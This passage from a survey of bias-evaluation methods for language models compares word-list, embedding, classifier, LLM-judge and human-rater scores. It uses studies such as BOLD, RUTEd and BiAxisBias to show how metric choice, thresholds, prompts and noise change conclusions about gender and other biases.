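Yang and colleagues then combined their best measures by training a small open model, rather than using a weighted sum. They trained it on 300 examples, 200 with labels based on ROUGE-1 scores and 100 with labels from people. It scored 0.896 overall and 0.967 on empty agreement. On a separate set of responses from another benchmark, HarmBench, it matched the human labels 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for HarmBench's own classifier. This 0.4-point lead was much smaller than the lead on the researchers' own test.

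## How far word-list and embedding scores disagree

*HarmMetric Eval* could rank measures because people already knew which of its responses were harmful. Most evaluations lack this information, so researchers have to pick a score without knowing whether another would have given the same result. Lexical and semantic scores usually agree on the direction of a large gap between two groups, but they can contradict each other when the gap is small.

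### Two gender scores on the same texts

Dhamala and colleagues scored 60,204 texts about professions using both a word list and embeddings. The texts came from Wikipedia and from three early language models, BERT, GPT-2 and CTRL (which they ran in three styles). The embedding scores were Gender-Max and Gender-Wavg. For the word-list score, they used nine words for each gender, such as "he", "himself" and "boys" for men. They counted a text as male if it contained more male words than female ones, and as neutral if it contained neither.

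Their results cover 24 combinations of profession and source. In three of these, Gender-Max and the word count lean in opposite directions:

| Texts | Gender-Max (male, female) | Gender-Wavg (male, female) | Word count (male, female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment, BERT | 133, 153 | 122, 104 | 104, 68 |
| Industry and manufacturing, Wikipedia | 29, 36 | 25, 31 | 23, 17 |
| Industry and manufacturing, CTRL (opinion style) | 66, 78 | 58, 66 | 60, 59 |
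| All 24 combinations | 2,439, 1,517 | 2,168, 1,246 | 1,999, 1,009 |

BERT generated 3,009 texts about arts and entertainment. Gender-Max classifies slightly more of them as about women than about men, while counting words gives a clear majority about men.

In all three reversals, Gender-Max found more female texts than male ones, while the word count found the opposite. Overall, Gender-Max found 22% more male texts than the word count did, but 50% more female ones. One possible reason is that the list of nine female words omits "actress", which always refers to a woman, while "actor" can refer to anyone.

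The two methods agreed on the direction in the other 21 combinations, including every source for science, which leaned male, and every source for healthcare, which leaned female. The size of the lean still varied between methods. CTRL's Wikipedia-style texts about the arts had 2.2 male texts for each female one by Gender-Max and 3.2 by the word count.

### The check against human labels

To find out which score was more accurate, Dhamala and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,020 of the texts as male, female or neutral. At least three people labeled each text, with the name of the profession hidden, and the majority label was treated as correct. The last two columns below are approximate counts calculated from the published precision and recall.

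| Score | Correlation with people | F1 | Gendered texts called neutral | Neutral texts called gendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-Max | 0.913 | 91.2 | 23 | 50 |
| Gender-Wavg | 0.919 | 89.1 | 62 | 47 |
| Word count | 0.879 | 85.6 | 132 | 16 |

All three scores did well, and the embedding scores did somewhat better than the word count. However, the word count and Gender-Max make opposite kinds of error. The word count misses texts whose only clue to gender is a word like "actress" or "duke", but it seldom labels a text as gendered when people consider it neutral. Gender-Max finds nearly all the gendered texts but also labels many neutral ones as gendered, because a single word past the cut-off is enough.

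These error rates can't hold for the full data. In the sample, Gender-Max classified 23% of the neutral texts and almost all of the others as gendered. At those rates, it would classify at least 23% of any collection as gendered, but the figure for the full data was only 6.57%. The word count has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it classified 7.5% of the neutral texts in the sample as gendered but only 5.0% of all the texts in the full data.

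An unusual sample probably explains this. Dhamala and colleagues call the sample random, but its scores cover the whole possible range, and people judged about four fifths of its texts to be male or female. Its neutral texts were probably harder to classify than most.

The sample therefore can't show which method is better on the full data, where most texts are neutral and false alarms matter more. Gender-Max labelled 948 more texts as gendered than the word count did. If its false-alarm rate on neutral texts were just 1.7 percentage points higher than the word count's, the extra false alarms would account for the entire difference.

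Automated scores matched human judgments much less closely for other qualities. On 1,960 texts, VADER's sentiment labels had a correlation of 0.52 with human labels. VADER found just over half of the texts that people considered positive or negative, and more than half of its negative labels were wrong. Its accuracy was 81%, but labeling every text "neutral" would have been about 75% accurate. On 152 texts, a toxicity classifier had a correlation of 0.58 with human judgments and missed about a third of the toxic texts.

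Gender was easier, probably because a single pronoun usually shows the gender of the person a text is about, whereas tone and offensiveness depend on the whole sentence.

### When the choice of tool reverses the result

The choice of software has also reversed a conclusion in measurements of sentiment and toxicity. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 write 20 completions for each of BOLD's prompts about male and female actors. They divided the average score for women by the average for men, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. With VADER the ratio was 1.03, slightly more favourable to women. With DistilBERT, a small language model that they describe as a sentiment classifier, it was 0.94, slightly more favourable to men.

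This comparison is between a lexicon and a learned classifier, so it is not evidence about embedding distances. A classifier may use embeddings internally, but people's labels determine what its score means, whereas cosine similarity is a fixed formula that nobody has fitted to judgements about sentiment or harm. The classifier itself is also in some doubt, because the paper links to a version of DistilBERT trained to answer questions.

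Two classifiers can also disagree. The next table gives ratios for GPT-3, with five completions of ten tokens (words or parts of words) per prompt. A ratio above 1 is unfavourable to women for toxicity but favourable for sentiment.

| Prompts | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective | Sentiment, VADER | Sentiment, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| HONEST | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

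On BOLD's prompts, texts about women were 83% more toxic than texts about men according to Detoxify, but 15% less toxic according to Perspective. Akyürek and colleagues found this disagreement in all four combinations of text length and randomness they tried, so chance is an unlikely cause. On HONEST's prompts, both tools scored the texts about women as more toxic.

BOLD's prompts may be part of the reason. They are openings of real Wikipedia sentences about different actors, so the men's and women's prompts differ in much more than gender. Akyürek and colleagues scored each prompt together with its completion. When the model adds ten tokens, a prompt of six to nine words makes up nearly half of the scored text, so some of the measured gap may come from Wikipedia's wording. HONEST's prompts, such as "The woman is the most", are much more alike.

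A ratio is also a poor summary of VADER scores, which run from −1 to 1. If the averages for two groups were 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio would be 2 even though both averages were almost neutral.

### Length, randomness, samples and prompts

Even with one tool, the settings of the experiment changed the result. These are toxicity ratios for GPT-2:

| Groups compared | Change in the experiment | Ratio before | Ratio after |
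|---|---|---|---|
| Sikhism / Hinduism | 40 new tokens instead of 10 | 18 | 3.8 |
| Women / men | 50 new tokens instead of 10 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Hispanic and Latino / European Americans | Ten most toxic of 20 completions instead of the single most toxic | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Women / men | HONEST prompts instead of BOLD | 1.07 | 1.27 |

The figure of 18 may be misleading because BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism. With 20 completions each, the average for Hinduism depends on 240 short texts. If almost none of them were toxic, the average would be close to zero, and dividing by it would turn a tiny difference into a large ratio.

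Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, could reverse which gender's texts were more toxic. When GPT-2 generated ten new tokens, its texts about men were more toxic than its texts about women at a temperature of 0.6, but less toxic at 1.0.

Whether longer completions seemed more biased depended on the measure. As they grew from 10 to 50 tokens, the toxicity ratio rose, the regard ratio slowly fell and the sentiment ratio hardly moved. Researchers using different measures on the same model and prompts could therefore disagree about whether there was a problem.

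Akyürek and colleagues also found errors that no change of settings would fix. One completion about "the ladies" calls a man a fool. Detoxify gave it a toxicity score of 0.88, which counts towards the women's average even though the insult is aimed at the man.

One recommendation is to publish a grid of scores instead of a single score. The rows are prompt sets and generation settings, and the columns are measures, including human ratings of a smaller sample. The grid stops a researcher from presenting one score as the answer, though it doesn't show which measure is right.

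### Different methods, different rankings

A company choosing a model may care less about the exact score than about which model comes out best. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, a study from IBM Research, ranked five models for gender and nationality bias: Flan-T5-XL, Granite 3 8B, Mistral Large, and Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used three methods:

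1. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which a model can fall back on a stereotype. The score is the share of correct answers.
2. A language model judge. The models answered about 350 loaded questions per category, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and Llama 3.1 70B rated each answer from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (unbiased).
3. Sentiment. The models completed 300 prompts that differed in the group they mentioned. A BERT classifier scored the results, and the bias was the largest difference between two groups' distributions of scores.

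The models ranked very differently depending on the measure. For nationality, the smaller Llama model came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the judge and last on sentiment.

Some individual verdicts are questionable. One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to everyone at a party, then asks who is a rude guest. The smaller Llama model replied that the question was not answerable and was marked wrong, although its caution does not suggest prejudice. Accuracy on BBQ also depends on reading comprehension, so a weak model could look biased only because it misunderstands the questions.

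Some of the judge's scores were also odd. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered, "They are competitive". The judge gave this 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A Llama answer that mentioned historical, social and psychological factors got 5, which counted as biased.

Berrayana and colleagues matched the categories and nationalities across methods and call their conditions strictly identical, but each method had its own prompts. The rankings may therefore differ because the models behaved differently in the three tasks, not because the scores measured the same behaviour differently. The study also has only five models and gives no margins of error for the rankings. It is good evidence that a ranking from one bias test may not hold on another. However, it is weak evidence about lexical and semantic scores, partly because it uses no word lists or embedding distances.

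### Studies of newer models

Few recent studies run a lexical and a semantic score on the same output. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) come close in *AccessEval*. They gave 21 models 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home, and nine versions of each that mentioned a disability. They then recorded how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse by VADER, by a regard classifier, and by a language model that judged accuracy, relevance and completeness. The table shows the results for five of the models.

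| Model | Worse by regard | Worse by VADER | Worse by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 61% | 50% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 59% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 56% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% | 51% | 34% |

Phi-4 ranked worst of the 21 models by regard and best by VADER. The rank correlation is −0.26 between regard and VADER, 0.29 between VADER and the judge, and −0.15 between regard and the judge. With 21 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so a model's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the others.

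The study's design may explain much of this. If VADER scores varied at random between answers, nearly half of the answers would count as worse. Panda and colleagues have no baseline from two versions of a neutral question, which makes it hard to know how much of a figure like 55% is due to the disability. An answer about a serious illness may also need more negative words than an answer about homework.

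Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write stories about workers in 15 occupations, and measured how varied the stories about each gender were. Their lexical score is based on shared runs of words, and their semantic score is the average cosine distance between the stories' embeddings. They also used classifiers to measure sentiment and regard.

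For the base model, before any training to follow instructions, the differences in favour of women were:

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content (embeddings) | 0.23 | Yes |
| Variety of wording (lexical) | 0.10 | No |
| Regard | 0.20 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.04 | No |

A researcher who measured only wording and sentiment would have reported no gender gap. However, the lexical and embedding scores for variety don't really contradict each other. Both showed more variety in stories about women, though the lexical result just missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.065). After further training, the embedding score instead showed more varied content in stories about men.

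The same study shows why counting pronouns can fail on current models. In 15.9% of the stories about a person of stated gender, the model wrote in the first person and used no gendered pronouns. A pronoun count would classify these stories as neutral. Gadhia and colleagues instead used a language model to identify the gender, and it was right for 90.5% of all the stories.

Two sentiment tools agreed closely in at least one case. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (Shan, Diana and Zhou, 2025) measured how much the sentiment of a response changes across 11 sets of pronouns, including "they" and newer ones such as "xe". On a scale where 1 means no change, Claude 4 scored 0.828 with VADER and 0.830 with a learned classifier. But the score doesn't show whether sentiment rose or fell, so the tools' results could still differ on which pronouns got more positive responses.

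### Word lists, judges and human readers

When two scores disagree, human readers can help show which is more accurate. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) collected 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, using pairs of prompts that were identical except that one asked for a story for a daughter and the other for a son. By their word lists, stories for sons contained 8.5% more agentic words, or about half a word per story, and 6.7% fewer communal words.

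Three reviewers then compared 50 pairs of stories. They agreed with each other well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 to 0.80 for the four main qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement. The word lists agreed with them much less consistently:

| Quality | Correlation between word list and reviewers |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion is clearly above zero. The reviewers read the same stories in which the program counted words, so chance differences between stories can't explain the low figures. A story can show a girl solving a problem without using any of the listed words for ability. But fifty pairs is a small sample, so the true correlation for agency could be much higher than 0.25.

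A fifth list, for careers, was almost useless because its eight words matched only 320 times in the whole collection and twice in the 50 pairs. The stories for sons contained 112% more career words, but that was an increase of only 0.02 words per thousand.

Replacing the lists with a language model did not solve the problem. The researchers had a model they call "GPT Astra-6" compare the same 50 pairs. Its agreement with the reviewers was between 0.18 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures use a different statistic from the correlations above, so we can't tell from them whether the model did better or worse than the lists.

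Scores from different language models can also be close to each other but differ from a lexicon's. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 transcripts of calls in which company managers answer analysts' questions. For sentiment, the average correlation between two models was 0.85, but the models' average had a correlation of about 0.3 with an established dictionary score. The transcripts record human speech, so the result may not carry over exactly to AI-generated text.

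Clear instructions did not guarantee agreement either. Boustanifar and Mansouri also told the models to count specific expressions, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words, a task much better suited to an ordinary program. It produced the lowest agreement of all 13 measures, at 0.23.

### Why two scores disagree

Scores can differ for four main reasons, and each calls for a different response.

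The simplest reason the scores disagree is that they measure different things. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 and Mistral described male CEOs as confident and decisive, and female CEOs as empathetic and collaborative. A language model judge found no bias because both descriptions were equally positive and professional. A count of agentic words would probably have shown a gap. Both results could be correct, because the judge assessed how favourable the descriptions were, while the count would measure what kind of praise they contained.

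Scores can also disagree about a single answer. *BiAxisBias* (2026) includes a prompt that makes a model choose whether a man or a woman is better suited to a career in science and technology. GPT-OSS 20B chose the man, then explained that this was an inaccurate stereotype. A score based on the choice would count the response as biased, but one based on the explanation would not. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in Nepali, models' agreement with stereotypes had a weak and often negative correlation with the bias in their completions.

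Two scores meant to measure the same thing can still have different errors. Errors are most harmful when they affect one group more than another. Suppose that 10% of responses about women and 10% of responses about men express sadness. If a classifier detects 80% of the sad responses about women but only 60% of those about men, it will report rates of 8% and 6%, even though the true rates are equal. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports an error of this kind in text written by people. The error may not take the same form in chatbot text about men.

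Two researchers using the same tool can classify a text differently if they choose different cut-offs. Dhamala and colleagues counted a text as positive if VADER scored it at least 0.5, whereas the 2026 study of men's emotions used 0.05. "The food is good" scores 0.44, so it is neutral under the first cut-off but positive under the second.

Thresholds for cosine similarity vary just as widely. Shan and colleagues treated two responses as substantially different below 0.3, while Parziale and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 in a worked example and 0.9 in their tests. A similarity of 0.55, typical of the open-ended completions in Bouchard's experiment, is above the first threshold but below the other two.

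Less visible settings can matter as much. The embedding model that Gadhia and colleagues used reads only 256 word pieces by default, which would have cut off the end of 98.5% of their stories, so they raised the limit to 512. The rule for combining sentence scores can also change the result. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) gives each story the score of its most strongly gendered sentence, much as Gender-Max uses the most strongly gendered word, but an average over all the sentences could indicate the opposite gender.

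Finally, noise can make scores disagree. Muthukumarana and colleagues had every model write each kind of story five times. In GPT-4.1's stories, the gap in agentic words favoured sons in some rounds and daughters in others, while the gap in communal words favoured daughters in all five. Someone who ran only one round might have drawn a firm conclusion about agency from a difference close to zero. Xu and colleagues point out that measures comparing single pairs of responses are particularly sensitive to this noise.

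### Telling the causes apart

Checking for noise first makes sense because it requires no human labelling. Researchers can generate the responses again, or repeatedly draw random samples from existing ones, and compute both scores each time. If the scores disagree in only some samples, the disagreement may be noise. Researchers should also compare two sets of responses about the same group, as a baseline.

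The next step is to compare the raw scores without cut-offs, or to try several cut-offs. If the contradiction appears at only one cut-off, the choice of cut-off is probably the cause.

If the disagreement remains, people need to read a random sample of the texts involved, without knowing which score gave which result. They should label each text for the exact quality that each score is supposed to measure, and the researchers should calculate the errors separately for each group. Error explains the disagreement if one score is usually wrong about its own target. If both are usually right, they are measuring different things, and averaging them would hide this.

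Among BERT's 3,009 texts about arts and entertainment, Gender-Max labelled 133 male and 153 female, while the word count labelled 104 male and 68 female. If male and female texts were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Gender-Max's would occur by chance about 26% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a lean towards women. A split at least as uneven as the word count's would occur less than 1% of the time. In the two reversals for industry and manufacturing, every split could easily be due to chance.

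Both methods scored the same arts texts, so chance doesn't explain why their results differ. Gender-Max found 29 more male texts and 85 more female texts than the word count did. The rule for combining words is part of the reason. Gender-Wavg uses the same embeddings and cut-offs but a different rule, and it found 122 male texts and 104 female ones, so it leans towards men.

To settle the remaining disagreements, someone would have to read the texts that Gender-Max labeled female and the word count labeled neutral. If most of them mention a woman, such as an actress or somebody's mother, the nine-word list is too short, but if most mention no woman, Gender-Max is wrong.

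## Whether the scores measure bias and harm

Two scores can agree even when both measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care, where software meant to find the patients with the greatest needs selected people for extra help by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. A second model that also predicted costs would probably have given similar scores.

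Two toxicity classifiers that both react to identity terms can both wrongly label "I am a gay man" as offensive, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct.

### Seven questions about a score

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The examples in the table apply them to scores for generated text.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | An "ethical risk" score near zero for polite advice on manipulating a relative does not |
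| Content validity | Does the score cover the whole concept and nothing else? | A count of insults leaves out stereotypes in the form of compliments |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with validated measures of the same thing? | A word list for ability barely agreed with people who read the same bedtime stories |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | The similarity between a question and its answer mostly reflects their topic |
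| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the score? | A gap in agentic words should predict which candidates readers prefer |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the concept? | A model with instructions to stereotype should score as more biased |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the score? | A developer could improve a HONEST score by training a model never to mention gay people |

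The hypothesis test takes little effort. The agentic-sentence classifier in Hossain and colleagues' experiment passed it, because the gap widened sharply when the instructions encouraged stereotypes. The classifier can therefore detect a blatant slant, though it might miss a subtle one.

The HONEST example in the last row arises because the score counts "he is gay" as a hurtful completion. A model that never mentioned gay people would get a less harmful score, although leaving a group out is itself a representational harm.

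Content validity also covers how a score combines its components. An ethical risk score that lets a pleasant tone offset dangerous advice could be combining them wrongly, even if each component is accurate.

### When nobody has defined bias

Nobody can check whether a score covers an undefined concept. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that 16% gave only a vague reason for studying it, or none. The papers' methods also often didn't match their aims. Thirty papers mentioned unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

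Papers also used the same label for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that embeddings place African American names near unpleasant words, or that classifiers rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns the people a text is about and the second concerns the people who wrote it, so lowering one would not necessarily lower the other.

Blodgett and colleagues recommend stating which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the two sentences about colleagues, the statement might be "The model presents women as helpers and men as leaders when their records are the same, which could keep women from being hired because employers prefer candidates who sound like leaders." Toxicity and sentiment would therefore be unsuitable as the main measure, because neither captures the difference between helping and leading.

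Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people hold different and sometimes incompatible views of what it is. Someone who wants half of all fictional nurses to be men and someone who wants stories to match the workforce will choose different reference shares for the same word count. A better formula can't resolve their dispute, because it is about values.

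### Agreement with the right measures

If several tests of bias measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree more with each other than with rankings from tests of something else, such as reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, ranked the models on every benchmark, and compared the rankings within and between groups.

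Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. This could mean that some of them are invalid, or that a word like "bias" covers several separate things and each benchmark measures a different one well. Benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

The clearest problem was with BBQ, the multiple-choice test that Berrayana and colleagues used. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, so BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning more than bias. This matters because, as Desai and colleagues point out, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

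Embedding scores can have the same fault. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise the habit of taking a convenient quantity, usually cosine similarity, and renaming it "bias" or "creativity" without checking. Their argument is easiest to see if an embedding has one part for a response's topic and another, at a right angle to it, for its advice. Suppose the topic part has length 3 and the advice part has length 1. Two responses on the same topic with exactly opposite advice then have a similarity of

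(3² − 1²) / (3² + 1²) = 8/10 = 0.8

If the topic part has length 5, the similarity is 24/26 = 0.92. The score mostly reflects the shared topic, even though the advice is still opposite.

Li and colleagues also argue that software can't learn from unlabelled text alone which direction in an embedding represents the advice. In their proof, the hidden factors behind a text follow a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution. Rotating all the factors together produces the same texts, so it's impossible to tell from the texts which rotation is right. Choosing between them requires extra information, such as human labels.

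One proposed remedy is to have a language model rewrite a text without the quality being measured, then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. If a letter has a similarity of 0.62 to a description of leadership and the rewritten letter has 0.55, the estimate for leadership is the difference, 0.07. This works only if the rewriting removes leadership and nothing else.

### Do standard tests predict realistic use?

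In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a standard measure of gender bias predicts what models write in more realistic tasks. They call many standard benchmarks "trick tests" because the situations are so artificial, and argue for evaluations based on "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects" (RUTEd).

Their standard test came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. They gave a model an opening such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of 11 male words coming next, then did the same for 11 female words. They scaled the two totals to add up to 1. The test covered 40 occupations, 20 with mostly female workers and 20 with mostly male ones.

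For the same occupations, they had models write three kinds of longer text:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a persona, which is a short sketch of an imaginary user that product designers work with
- a simple paragraph about a worker for people learning English

They collected at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and classified each text as male or female by the majority of its pronouns. The share of male texts then took the place of the probability of a male word. With p_m for male and p_f for female, the three metrics are:

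neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = average of (p_s − p_a)

Here p_s is the figure for the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation, and p_a is the figure for the other gender. The next table shows how three invented models would score on nurses and engineers.

| Model | Male nurses | Male engineers | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
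| Follows every stereotype | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes only about women | 0% | 0% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high neutrality score means that a model is far from neutral, despite the score's name. The score doesn't distinguish the first two models, so the other metrics are useful.

The study covered nine models, all now old: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers could run the standard test only on the Llama and Flan-PaLM models, because they had no access to next-word probabilities for the other two. The table gives the rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic task for those seven models.

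| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12, so a model's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the others. For each metric, Lum and colleagues also checked whether the least biased of the seven models on the standard test was the least biased on each realistic task. It was not in any of the nine comparisons.

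However, seven models are too few to establish that there is no relationship. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderately useful test could easily have produced these results. Nine failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time if the choices were random. Lum and colleagues also counted the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased in that comparison. The study gives good reason not to assume that the standard test works, but it is weaker evidence that the test is useless.

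Scores on one realistic task didn't predict scores on another well either. Averaged over the three metrics, the correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A teacher who wants balanced English exercises therefore can't reliably choose a model by how balanced its bedtime stories are.

These tasks are also only a partial step towards measuring harm. A story's majority pronouns show whom it is about, but not whether it portrays that person as a leader or a helper, and nobody measured how the stories affected children. Lum and colleagues warn that their tasks are for research and that practitioners should not base decisions on them.

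Questionnaires have a similar problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models psychological tests of sexism and racism. It found that the tests agreed with each other as theory predicts, but not with the models' behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters. Some correlations were negative, so models that seemed less prejudiced on a test tended to show more prejudice in the task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) got better predictions by asking about a specific behaviour instead of general personality. Even in that study, models that expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses on a test of implicit bias.

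However, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how models treat named politicians, companies and countries, and found that results from artificial sentences correlated strongly with results from real benchmark texts. It used both kinds of text for the same tasks, though, so artificial wording may be less of a problem than an artificial task.

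### Bias in embeddings and bias in applications

An older version of this question concerned embeddings. Around 2020, many researchers tried to reduce bias in embeddings in the hope that software built on them would also become fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested that assumption in four steps:

1. Train an embedding and measure its bias with WEAT.
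2. Build an application on the embedding and measure how much its errors differ between groups.
3. Make the embedding more or less biased, either by changing the balance of stereotyped sentences in its training text or by moving words closer together or further apart.
4. Repeat the measurements and see whether the two kinds of bias rise and fall together.

They did this for hundreds of trained models, using word2vec and fastText embeddings. One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a word like "she" refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system might wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The other was hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

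For coreference, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with application bias when the embeddings were word2vec, but not significantly when they were fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and application bias had no overall relationship, but the correlation with one kind of error was positive when the researchers had adjusted the finished embeddings and negative when they had changed the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, none of the correlations was positive.

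*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) later found partial support for WEAT. It repeated the analysis with WEAT word sets taken from the application tests, so that both would measure the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech detection. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's accuracy (F1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

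Using the same dataset for both measurements can also make a measure look more general than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an experiment that had found a strong correlation between a model's internal bias and its bias in an application, both measured on the same dataset. When the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset, the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025).

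None of these applications generates text, and current chatbots don't use fixed word embeddings of this kind. The results still matter for anyone who uses distances inside a model to predict its behaviour. Those predictions need to be checked for each use, and checking them already requires measuring the behaviour directly.

### Changing only the test conditions

A score that depends heavily on the test's wording can't be a good measure of the model. *BiAxisBias* measured this dependence on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its main experiment combined 200 statements about stereotypes with 401 prompt templates, producing 641,600 responses. The templates varied the task, the wording, the tone and the role the model had to play.

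In one test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with each statement, wording the question five ways. For 17.1% of the model-statement pairs, the answer changed at least once. Some of this was noise, because models can answer the same question differently even at their least random setting. With three wordings, 10.5% of answers changed, compared with 6.3% when the same question was asked three times, so more than half of the instability would have occurred without rewording.

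Changing the wording moved a model's overall score by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When the researchers presented the same statements in the style of four different bias tests, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed places at least once. For five of those pairs, the reversal was too large to be likely by chance.

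Spreading the same number of responses over more templates is a good way to reduce the problem. The next table shows the errors with 200 responses per model, relative to the average over all 360 templates that gave comparable answers.

| Source of the 200 responses | Average error, percentage points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random mix of templates | 1.86 | 4.8% |
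| Planned mix covering 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

A random mix of templates worked about as well as a carefully planned one and required no more responses than a single template. Mixing templates makes the score more reliable but not necessarily more valid, because the 360-template average is only a reference point and all the templates could share a fault, such as asking about stereotypes far more directly than real users do.

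### Human raters as referees

Researchers usually check an automatic score against human judgement, as Dhamala and colleagues did for gender. People agree well on whether a text is about a woman but less on whether it is harmful, and their answers depend partly on who they are.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated texts about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A simple correction, such as raising every outsider's rating by the same amount, would therefore not work.

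Such differences can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose texts about two groups are equally toxic according to each group's own members, but outsiders overrate the toxicity of texts about one group and underrate it for the other. If outsiders label all the texts, a classifier trained on their labels could show a gap that neither group would recognise.

Raters' instructions also affect their judgments. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive after learning about possible differences in dialect.

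Many rating teams aren't diverse enough to reveal such differences. For example, *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used labels from 16 men from one country, all trained in machine learning. Their labels can't show whether women would have judged the same texts differently, even if the labels are careful and consistent.

Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement. If half the raters find a joke harmless and half find it very offensive, the average is a moderate score that matches nobody's view. Reporting the ratings by group is more informative, provided each group has enough raters to distinguish real differences between groups from individual quirks.

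### Language models as referees

Language models are much cheaper raters than people, and they often agree with each other more than people do. *StereoTales* (2026) had people and 23 models rate the harmfulness of 1,580 associations. On a typical association, the models' ratings varied less than the people's. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found the same pattern in labels for harmful posts about American elections.

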